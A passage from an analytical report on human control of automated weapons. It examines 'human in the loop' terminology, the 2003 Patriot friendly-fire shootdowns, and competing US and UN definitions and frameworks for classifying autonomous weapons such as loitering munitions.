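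Shukla proposes putting airspace control and air defence under one authority, which could ensure that everyone has working equipment and the same procedures. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* questions central control, because events can move too fast and information can be too scattered for one authority to coordinate everything. The *Gettysburg* case gives each side some support. A single commander might have noticed the missing plan and the faulty equipment in the days before the strike, but the carrier's staff already had the power to overrule the ship and did not use it in time.

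### Control, information and "humanwashing"

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that "in the loop" mixes up two ideas. An engineering control loop exists to change what a machine does. When a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop", you expect to receive information and normally do nothing about it. A company can therefore say a person is in the loop when that person only receives reports, and its customers may assume the person controls the outcome.

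The *Gettysburg* announced over the radio that it was engaging a track. Under command by negation, this was both information for the strike group's staff and their chance to object. If they treated it only as news, their silence let the engagement continue. This is only a possible explanation for the delay, because the published accounts do not establish what the watch commander was thinking.

Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance **humanwashing** and compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. Humanwashing means mentioning a human's involvement to make an automated system sound safer, without showing that the person improves its decisions. Some laws may encourage this. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people certain protections only when a decision is based "solely on automated processing". An organisation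 that adds a person to the process may therefore escape some obligations, even if that person has no effect on the decisions.

The paper also argues that most AI decision systems contain no real loop, because their decisions do not routinely flow back to the sources of their information. That may be true of software that assesses loan applications, but the objection is weaker for weapons. A missile battery tracks a target, fires, and tracks the target again to see what happened. For weapons, the confusion between being informed and being in control matters more than whether there is a loop.

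Humanwashing is a plausible danger, but its extent is not yet known. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often people use "human in the loop" misleadingly or how much the phrase reassures others. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what people "in the loop" actually do, including how often they overrule the AI.

### What the phrase can still tell a court

Courts and the public often need to know whether a person had to approve an action before it happened, and "in the loop" is a short way to say that someone did. In the *Gettysburg* case, this directs attention to the captain's decision, which investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent". If the ship had been set to fire automatically, they would have had to ask who chose that setting and whether the choice was justified. A juror can understand this difference without knowing about data links. A more complete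 description, with ten parties and 45 pairs, could make it easier for a commander to hide that nobody had to approve the shot.

This is a good reason to keep the phrase as a statement about authority. The European rule on solely automated decisions depends on a similar distinction, so lawyers would need some way to express it even if the phrase fell out of use. But the phrase does not establish that the person could have caught a mistake. Britain's data protection regulator already insists that human input be "meaningful". A court could test that by asking questions that Wilson and colleagues raise, such as what the person could see, when they could intervene, and whether intervening would have had any effect.

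The image of one person in a loop can also encourage investigators to look no further than that person. Eyer recalls that naval staff used to call a ship's commander "the sacrificial captain". The Navy replaced the *Gettysburg*'s captain in January 2025, but its investigation found that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and lack of proficiency.

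## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These were two of the system's 11 engagements, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of a classified review, judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the missiles and probably the ninth.

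Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The US Army's findings remain classified, but Hawley quotes from them. The Army had asked him to explain how it got into this position.

### A mode built for nuclear war

Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator authorises each shot, was a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous air-defence missile. But an engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s against Soviet nuclear missiles. Once a Safeguard crew had permission to engage, the computer ran most of the battle.

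That made sense at the edge of space during a nuclear attack, when missing a warhead would be far worse than wasting an interceptor. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. In Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were nine missiles to shoot down. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 missile warnings, nearly a third, would have been for friendly aircraft.

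Automatic mode, which Hawley calls "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Early studies by his team suggested that Patriot's automatic logic was too brittle to use against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

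### Choices after the 1991 Gulf War

The apparent success of automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 changed the Army's attitude. Some of that success was illusory. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* recounts that the war's first Patriot engagement was a false alarm with no incoming missile, though it seemed to be the first wartime interception of a ballistic missile. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent during the war. Congress's auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

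Hawley also heard of warning signs, several near misses in which automatic mode had misclassified friendly aircraft. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* notes that false alarms became less frequent after the war's first eight days, possibly because people refined their judgement or adjusted their procedures. If so, experienced people were making up for some of the system's weaknesses.

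The Army then reduced its crews' experience by making automatic mode the usual way of operating, assigning less experienced soldiers and shortening their training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this.

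Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had been making this argument for more than a decade, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust it, were poorly suited to Iraq.

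### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. The crew sent an electronic query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

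The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) shows how several checks failed together. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover models worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's transponder should have answered the query with an encrypted Mode 4 code. It had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for returning without a working transponder, but the airmen did not know they needed it.

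Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The board judged that this made the accident more likely, though loading the code would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture, which might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

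Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board estimated about one minute, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give 10 to 60 seconds for identifying a Patriot target and another 20 for selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile. With a minute, the crew could have made at least a quick attempt at identification, but 10 seconds would have left them barely on the loop. The British figure is probably more reliable, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

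### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready".

Pilots were already wary of Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the battery. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

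White was returning to the carrier on 2 April when a battery shot him down near Karbala. Public accounts give the order of events but few times:

1. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected it too, and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.
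3. The tactical director, the officer running the battle at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher engaged the track. Two missiles launched.
5. White radioed that he had seen two launches and tried to evade them. The missiles destroyed his aircraft less than 10 seconds later.

Hawley believes that the director wanted only to prepare to fire, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) instead reports US Central Command's finding that the command centre ordered the launch. But the passage of the findings that NBC News Clone quotes is closer to Hawley's account, because in it the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", in violation of proper procedures.

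The accounts also differ about what was on the radar. Central Command found that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. When the interceptor arrived and switched on its seeker, it found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

Both accounts could be partly right. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", but if interference between the radars had created the track, the second battery's report was not an independent check on the first.

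Patriot crews had seen false tracks before. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, describes in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how operators saw nonexistent missiles and American aircraft labelled as missiles. The Register (2004) quotes an account of a Raytheon technician bursting in and shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

### What would a loop label have revealed?

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 | Would a loop label have revealed it? |
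|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and vigilance | The crew had trained on generic threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Training had stressed rote drills over judgement | No |
| Mode confusion | None reported | The director apparently did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" | Yes, if it showed what a ready launcher would do |
| Brittleness | A descending aircraft fitted the broad missile criteria | Interference created a false missile track | No |
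| Coordination | The battery lacked codes and a direct link to headquarters | Two batteries and the command centre reinforced one another's error | No |

Both crews responded promptly to what their screens showed, but they lacked the skill to question it. The crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked much of the information needed to do so. Inattention therefore explains little about these shootdowns, although the Army named its follow-up study the Patriot Vigilance project.

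Terms such as "human in the loop" give a misleading picture of the F/A-18 shootdown. A human was in the loop, since the launchers were on standby and could not fire until a person gave an order. But if Hawley is right, the director approved a launch without knowing it. Under the new safeguard, an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire, at least for a battery in automatic mode.

But a label on the director's screen showing that the battery would fire as soon as a launcher was ready might have prevented the launch, because he did not know this. Loop terms could therefore be useful to operators as descriptions of what a machine will do next. A policy document that classified Patriot as "in the loop" or "on the loop" would not have helped the director.

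US policy required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement met even if control meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system is in practice fully automated if its crew is poorly trained.

### Operators, equipment or policy?

An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the F/A-18 engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The timing supports Hawley's view, because if the missiles reached White less than 10 seconds after he saw them, the director had very little time to realise he had started an engagement, recognise the mistake and abort. Central Command later announced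 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Central Command blamed the Tornado's loss on its transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. This explains the Tornado's loss well but the F/A-18's poorly, since a false track has no transponder to reply.

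Faulty equipment only partly explains even the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Some aircraft were bound not to reply, so commanders needed rules that made a missing reply less dangerous.

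Command policy explains more. The British board criticised the rules of engagement, the training to fire early, and air routes that took no account of where Patriot batteries were. The usual defence of firing quickly is that hesitation could let a missile through, and commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads. This is a good argument for the rules on ballistic missiles, since Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, but a weaker one for the rules on anti-radiation missiles. By Hawley's count, the 11 engagements were nine ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so the only target that American Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the misidentified Tornado.

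*Machine Failing* also examines the earlier history of how the Army bought the software. Developers set the requirements early and did most of their testing with soldiers at the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley recalls that an insect landing on one early interface could change its settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. The theory of "normal accidents" holds that complex, tightly linked systems inevitably fail through unexpected interactions. *Machine Failing* uses this history to challenge that theory, because most of Patriot's identification problems were well known before the war.

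This explains why known faults survived for so long, but not the missing Mode 1 codes, the delayed communications equipment or the standby order, all of which arose from how the Army deployed and ran its batteries during the war. Better software or better-trained crews might have made those problems less dangerous.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force responded to the second shootdown by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This put a person firmly in the loop, but there is often too little time to get permission to engage a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

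The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. The British review recommended testing every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warning cover all types of failure.

The Army also tried adding a fire coordination centre to each battalion, so that a larger team with a better view of the airspace would decide whether to fire. Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of this arrangement and new software. The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. The Army had therefore not yet fixed its training, and the test does not show how well the new arrangement would work with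 skilled crews.

Hawley's 2017 account lists what remained undone. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He sets three requirements for using such systems prudently:

- Users must accept that the system is fallible, and learn from experience when to trust it.
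- Crews need a high level of expertise, which they develop through hands-on practice with difficult cases.
- Developers must test designs with skilled users early enough to change them.

The first is the easiest, and Hawley says the Army has made the most progress on it. The other two require the Army to keep people in their jobs longer and to let test results delay a programme.

Evidence since 2017 is patchy. In June 2025, Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. Their tactical director was a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose account appears in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched*. Caine also described repeated and extended deployments to the Middle East. Such crews may have far more time at the console than those of 2003, but long waits for an attack don't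 give them practice with difficult cases.

Terrill (2026) reports in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* that the Army planned to merge its air and missile defence jobs into a new specialty from October 2026. This could let soldiers build on their experience as they move between units, or it could spread their training over more equipment. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), which campaigns for missile defence, says coordination also remains a problem. It blames poor integration of Army and Air Force defences for the loss of a radar aircraft in Saudi Arabia during the war with Iran. It also reports that an Iranian F-5, a design from the 1960s, bombed an American camp in Kuwait after flying in below Patriot's radar coverage.

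AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, rather than a ground battery, may have fired the missiles that brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. The loss is therefore not evidence of another Patriot failure.

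## How should weapons be classified, if not by loops?

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Terms like "human in the loop" fit it badly because a person decides to launch it, but software may choose what it hits. Critics of these terms and of levels of automation have proposed other ways to classify such weapons, which are easier to compare using a hypothetical case.

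Suppose an army unit sends a munition to hunt enemy radar trucks in an area five kilometres square, where it can circle for 40 minutes. When its software recognises a truck, the munition sends the operator a picture, then waits 15 seconds before diving. The unit can set it to dive only if the operator approves, or to dive unless the operator objects. Jamming cuts the radio link a fifth of the time. Twenty minutes into one flight, friendly soldiers drive a captured radar truck into the area. Brigade headquarters knows about the truck, but the operator does not.

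### Echelons, phases and trade-offs

In 2012, the Defense Science Board told the US armed forces to abandon levels of autonomy and offered a framework to replace them. It described the framework as a candidate that the Department of Defense should refine. Designers who use it examine a system by command echelon, by mission phase and by the trade-offs in the design.

An echelon is a position in the chain of command. The operator looks after the munition's flight, camera, radio link and condition. A team leader makes and revises the mission plan and coordinates several munitions. The mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. People, software or both together can do any of these jobs. The Board warned that giving more autonomy to one part of a system makes coordination between echelons more important. In the example, nearly all the automation is at the operator's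 echelon, while the knowledge about the captured truck is at headquarters. A designer who wrote this down would probably ask how headquarters could change the search area during a flight.

The Board divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. Before launch, the team leader chooses the area and the type of target. During the flight, the software searches for and selects a target. At the end, the munition has to land, crash harmlessly or find a target before its battery runs out. Dividing the mission this way shows that the most important human decision may be made 40 minutes before the munition acts on it.

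The five trade-offs are harder to apply. The Board compares autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do but can pop if designers ignore any of the five. The trade-off it calls fitness is between optimal performance in situations that designers understand and resilience in others. Software tuned to recognise a radar truck precisely may fail to recognise one under netting. Another, called plans, is between efficiency and thoroughness. A munition that saves computing power by not rechecking its assumptions can keep following an outdated plan, such as treating every radar truck in the area as hostile.

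The impact trade-off is between centralised and distributed decisions. Getting it right lets each echelon take the actions that suit it, but coordination can take a lot of effort. The perspectives trade-off is between local and global views. The munition's camera shows one truck in detail and headquarters has the map, but sending everyone everything would overload them and slow their decisions. Finally, the responsibility trade-off is between short-term and long-term goals. If the munition reliably handles the flying, people can concentrate on the purpose of the mission. If the army divides responsibility badly, collaboration breaks down, and one warning sign is that units start shifting risk or blame to each other.

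Of the alternatives, this framework gives a designer the best chance of foreseeing the strike on the captured truck, but it is not really a classification. Three echelons, three phases and five trade-offs make 45 combinations to consider, and none has a pass mark. The Board said that balancing optimality and resilience would require a formal measure of brittleness. Two careful analysts could examine the same munition and disagree about whether its design was acceptable. The Board illustrated the trade-offs with real problems it had seen in drones such as the Predator, but these examples don't show that designers who use the framework avoid such problems.

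### A list of functions

In 2016, cognitive systems engineers proposed function allocation as a method for regulators. Diplomats had held three years of expert meetings on autonomous weapons at the UN and made little progress on how to define autonomy, how much human control to require, whom to hold accountable or how to certify a weapon. The engineers thought the talks lacked a shared technical language. They argued that any definition of a weapon's autonomy should also define the team of people and machines that uses it, and that function allocation could describe that team.

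This form of function allocation is broader than the Fitts list. Regulators would list a weapon's functions and record who has authority to perform each one and who is responsible for the outcome. The table does this for the munition in its veto setting, assuming the army holds the operator responsible for whatever the munition hits.

| Function | Who performs it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
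| Choosing the area and type of target | Team leader | Team leader |
| Recognising a truck and treating it as hostile | Software | Operator |
| Keeping track of friendly vehicles | Headquarters | Operator |
| Stopping a dive | Operator | Operator |

The operator is responsible for recognising the truck and for knowing where friendly vehicles are, but does neither job. Cognitive systems engineers call this a mismatch between authority and responsibility, and researchers have counted such mismatches in airline cockpits to compare different ways of dividing the work. A regulator could also count them in weapons and ask an army to justify each mismatch.

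The engineers also adopted five requirements from earlier research. Each person or machine must be capable of every function it receives, and of all its functions together. The division of work must require only a reasonable amount of teamwork, suit the way the work changes, and result from deliberate design. An operator who can judge one picture in 15 seconds meets the requirement for a single function. If the same operator supervises four munitions and all four find a truck at once, the operator has less than four seconds for each picture and does not meet the requirement for all functions together.

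The engineers got their most useful result by comparing legal texts. They listed the functions in three US classes of weapon and in two proposed definitions of meaningful human control, the demand that people have real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. They found that either definition would have made all three classes illegal, because both required a person to control target engagement, which the US classes assigned to the weapon. That could have banned weapons that armed forces already used without controversy. A delegate who read only the definitions' general phrases about human judgement might not have noticed this.

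A list of functions has two weaknesses in the munition case. It includes only the functions that someone thought of, and an analyst who had never considered captured trucks might leave out tracking friendly vehicles. The five requirements also concern performance, so they don't settle whether a person must take part in the decision to kill. A munition that always obeyed the laws of war could meet the requirements without an operator. People who object in principle to machines making that decision would want a classification that shows when a machine makes it.

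### Approval and veto

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the loop terms but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output by default and the person can only prevent, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

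These definitions explicitly separate approval (level 5 on the ten-level scale) from a veto (level 6). Baum and Laux write that the person's causal role changes "in kind, not merely in degree" between these levels, although the numbering makes the change look like any other step.

The break matters most when communication fails. Suppose the unit flies the munition 1,000 times, and it finds a single enemy truck on 900 flights and a single friendly truck on the other 100. When the link works, the operator approves every attack on an enemy truck and stops four in five attacks on friendly ones.

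| Setting | Enemy trucks hit | Friendly trucks hit |
|---|---|---|
| Dives only if the operator approves | 720 | 16 |
| Dives unless the operator objects | 900 | 36 |

The software, the operator and the jamming are the same in both settings. Requiring approval prevents 20 strikes on friendly trucks but also 180 on enemy ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the war, but a commander should know about the choice before launch.

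Baum and Laux also distinguish three times when someone on the loop can act. An operator who watches the flight can stop this dive. An officer who reviews recordings each week can change only later flights. A team leader who sets the area and target list beforehand limits what the munition may do, but doesn't judge any particular truck. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and they count it as being on the loop only if people can observe the results and revise the limits. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which acts too fast for the driver to intervene but has a sensitivity setting the driver can adjust.

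This meaning of "on the loop" is wider than the usual one in debates on weapons. When the link is down, nobody can stop the munition in time, so everyone is out of the loop by the usual definition, but the team leader may still be on it by Baum and Laux's. An army could use the wider meaning to suggest that a munition with no radio is supervised, so it would have to add that the control was anticipatory.

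The label also depends on which decision an analyst has in mind, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, and this ambiguity is harder to remove. No strike can happen unless someone launches the munition, so the person who launches it is in the loop for the attack as a whole. In the veto setting, however, the operator is only on the loop for the choice of a particular truck. A government that wanted to reassure the public could truthfully mention only the launch. The definitions therefore work only if the label names the decision, as in "on the loop for the choice of vehicle".

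Even a precise label describes only a person's causal position. Baum and Laux treat the capacity to intervene as a separate question. They define a human overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. An operator who approves every picture without looking is in the loop but does not oversee the system. A well-prepared operator with a veto may provide more protection.

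The operator in the example has the position but lacks the capacity. If jamming delays the picture by eight seconds, the operator has only seven seconds left to act. Even with the full 15, the operator would see a captured truck that looks like an enemy one. Baum and Laux point out that people in the same causal position can also differ in how independently they judge. An operator who sees only the image the software has selected and labelled has little separate basis for disagreeing with the software.

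Their taxonomy shows where to look for such problems but does not measure them. They concede that it is hard to specify how much risk an overseer must remove, because there is no agreed standard for "safe enough".

### The American and UN definitions

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, defines three overlapping classes of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but lets operators intervene and stop an engagement. Sari (2026), a scholar of international law, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill that role.

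The UN text comes from a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it in September. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system.

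Before the group adopted this paragraph, its chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. Limiting a weapon to a class does not take it outside the definition, so the munition that hunts any radar truck in its area is included, even though people chose both the area and the type of truck.

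The table applies the definitions to four versions of the munition. The last column uses Baum and Laux's terms for the choice of vehicle.

| Version | US directive | UN text, as the chair reads it | Causal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes in on one truck that the operator chose before launch | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if it cannot also choose targets itself | In the loop |
| Dives only if the operator approves | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if nobody can switch off the need for approval | In the loop |
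| Dives unless the operator objects | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside | On the loop |
| Has no radio link and dives at any matching truck | Autonomous | Inside | On the loop only through limits set in advance |

Both official definitions distinguish between approval and veto. Unlike the UN text, the directive also separates weapons that an operator can stop from weapons that nobody can stop. But neither definition depends on whether the operator has enough time or information to stop a mistake, though the directive covers interfaces and testing elsewhere.

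Because the UN definition emphasizes capability, it covers the munition in the example even when the unit has chosen the approval setting, since the munition also has a veto setting. By the same reasoning, the definition could cover a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, because the battery can also engage crewed aircraft automatically. This helps explain why states found the definition difficult. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* lists the inclusion of existing defensive systems among the controversial points, along with the role of the operator. The American class of semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on what the weapon is intended to do, so a munition that is a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN definition might be semi-autonomous under the American one.

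France reminded other delegations in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that the text is not law. Türkiye put on record that it regards the definition as descriptive, and that references to human control do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised in advance, an arrangement close to Baum and Laux's anticipatory control.

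In November 2026 a review conference of the convention failed to start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the experts will continue until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The September wording could therefore still change.

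### Can inspectors apply these classifications?

Lawyers have a good reason to prefer short definitions, because an inspector has to decide whether a particular weapon falls under a rule, and two inspectors should reach the same answer. For this reason, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof objected to describing autonomy along several dimensions. She accepted that fine gradations may help researchers and developers, but thought them unnecessarily precise for a legal document about weapons that might use lethal force independently. The Board's 45 combinations would be even harder to apply consistently. A rule about "balancing perspectives" would also be hard to enforce, because a state accused of breaking it could find an expert to say that it had complied.

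The UN text shows how describing a whole system can cause trouble. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair had added "functionally" only in that version. The final text replaced this with "operating together", which the chair said meant much the same.

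Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be operating together. In a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find, confirm and attack a target may change from one moment to the next. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon, or which parts need the legal review that international law requires of new weapons. Inspectors need a fixed boundary, so they can't redraw it to suit the question, as an analyst of a joint system can.

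Short definitions can also be hard to apply. In another United Nations transcript, a Nigerian delegate praised the definition as clear, functional and technologically neutral. But the chair says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the group needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on its whole text. He still had to explain what "capable of" and "specific group of targets" meant. The engineers who proposed function allocation warned that vague terms leave each government or manufacturer to interpret them, and a manufacturer may follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

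The objection also depends on who the inspectors are. Türkiye insisted that each state conduct its own legal reviews, and no international body now inspects autonomous weapons. A state's own reviewers can read the design documents, question the crew and watch trials, so a list of functions is not too complicated for them. A foreign inspector would find the list much harder to check, because armed forces keep such details secret, so a treaty with outside inspections would need a simpler test.

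Baum and Laux's distinction can supply a test. Inspectors could fly the munition over a test range with a suitable target, withhold approval and see whether it dives, then cut the radio link and repeat the test. They would need no theory of joint systems, and two inspectors should get the same result. The test covers only the settings that the inspectors try, and new software could change the result the next day. But a rule based on capability also has that problem.

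The most practical approach is probably to use the simple test to decide which weapons need close review, then review those weapons against a list of functions. The Board's framework would be more useful to designers, who can still change the weapon. Its open-ended questions are good for discovering problems but poorly suited to reaching a verdict.

A simple test at the start does let manufacturers avoid the UN definition. A munition that can never strike without approval falls outside it, even if its operator approves every picture within two seconds. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name were in the loop in this sense. A law that closely reviewed only weapons capable of acting without approval would miss such cases, so the review also has to cover weapons whose operators must approve every strike.

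## How can meaningful human control become a design requirement?

Inspectors cannot test whether a munition is under meaningful human control until someone specifies what would count as failing, whereas they can test whether it dives without approval. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the phrase. It became influential because it concerns critical decisions about lethal force and calls for control of a certain quality, but it left open which rules should follow. The danger of a vague standard had already become clear in Patriot units, where officials accepted a soldier at the console as "positive human control".

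### Two conditions from moral philosophy

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street, know that he ought to help and still be unable to go outside. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but it does not respond to his reasons. They ask when a weapon's behaviour responds to human reasons, and propose two conditions.

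The first is **tracking**, which means that a system, including the people in it, must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. If children arrive at a target, the system has to detect them and change its behaviour because a commander now has a reason not to attack.

A system can give the right answers without tracking the right thing. Researchers once trained software to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and it appeared to work well. But most of the wolves stood in snow, and the software was recognising the snow. A tester could have found this by showing it a husky in snow. A test of tracking therefore has to change the morally relevant facts and leave the rest alone, for example by showing the same truck in the same field but with friendly soldiers inside the truck.

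The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person meet both requirements. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with those limits, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the condition, even though the organisation as a whole has the necessary knowledge and responsibility.

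Neither condition requires an operator to approve each attack. Designers and commanders can exercise control in advance if the weapon later responds to their reasons. The conditions also do not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both.

An engineer still could not build to these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Someone with the authority to settle both questions has to do so before design starts.

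### From four properties to five tests

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring the conditions closer to engineering. The group included engineers, designers and philosophers, and worked out four properties by brainstorming and sorting ideas, so the properties are proposals rather than experimental findings:

1. **An explicit moral domain.** Designers state where the system can operate and also where it ought to. A munition may be able to hit a truck beside a hospital, but its domain can exclude trucks beside hospitals.
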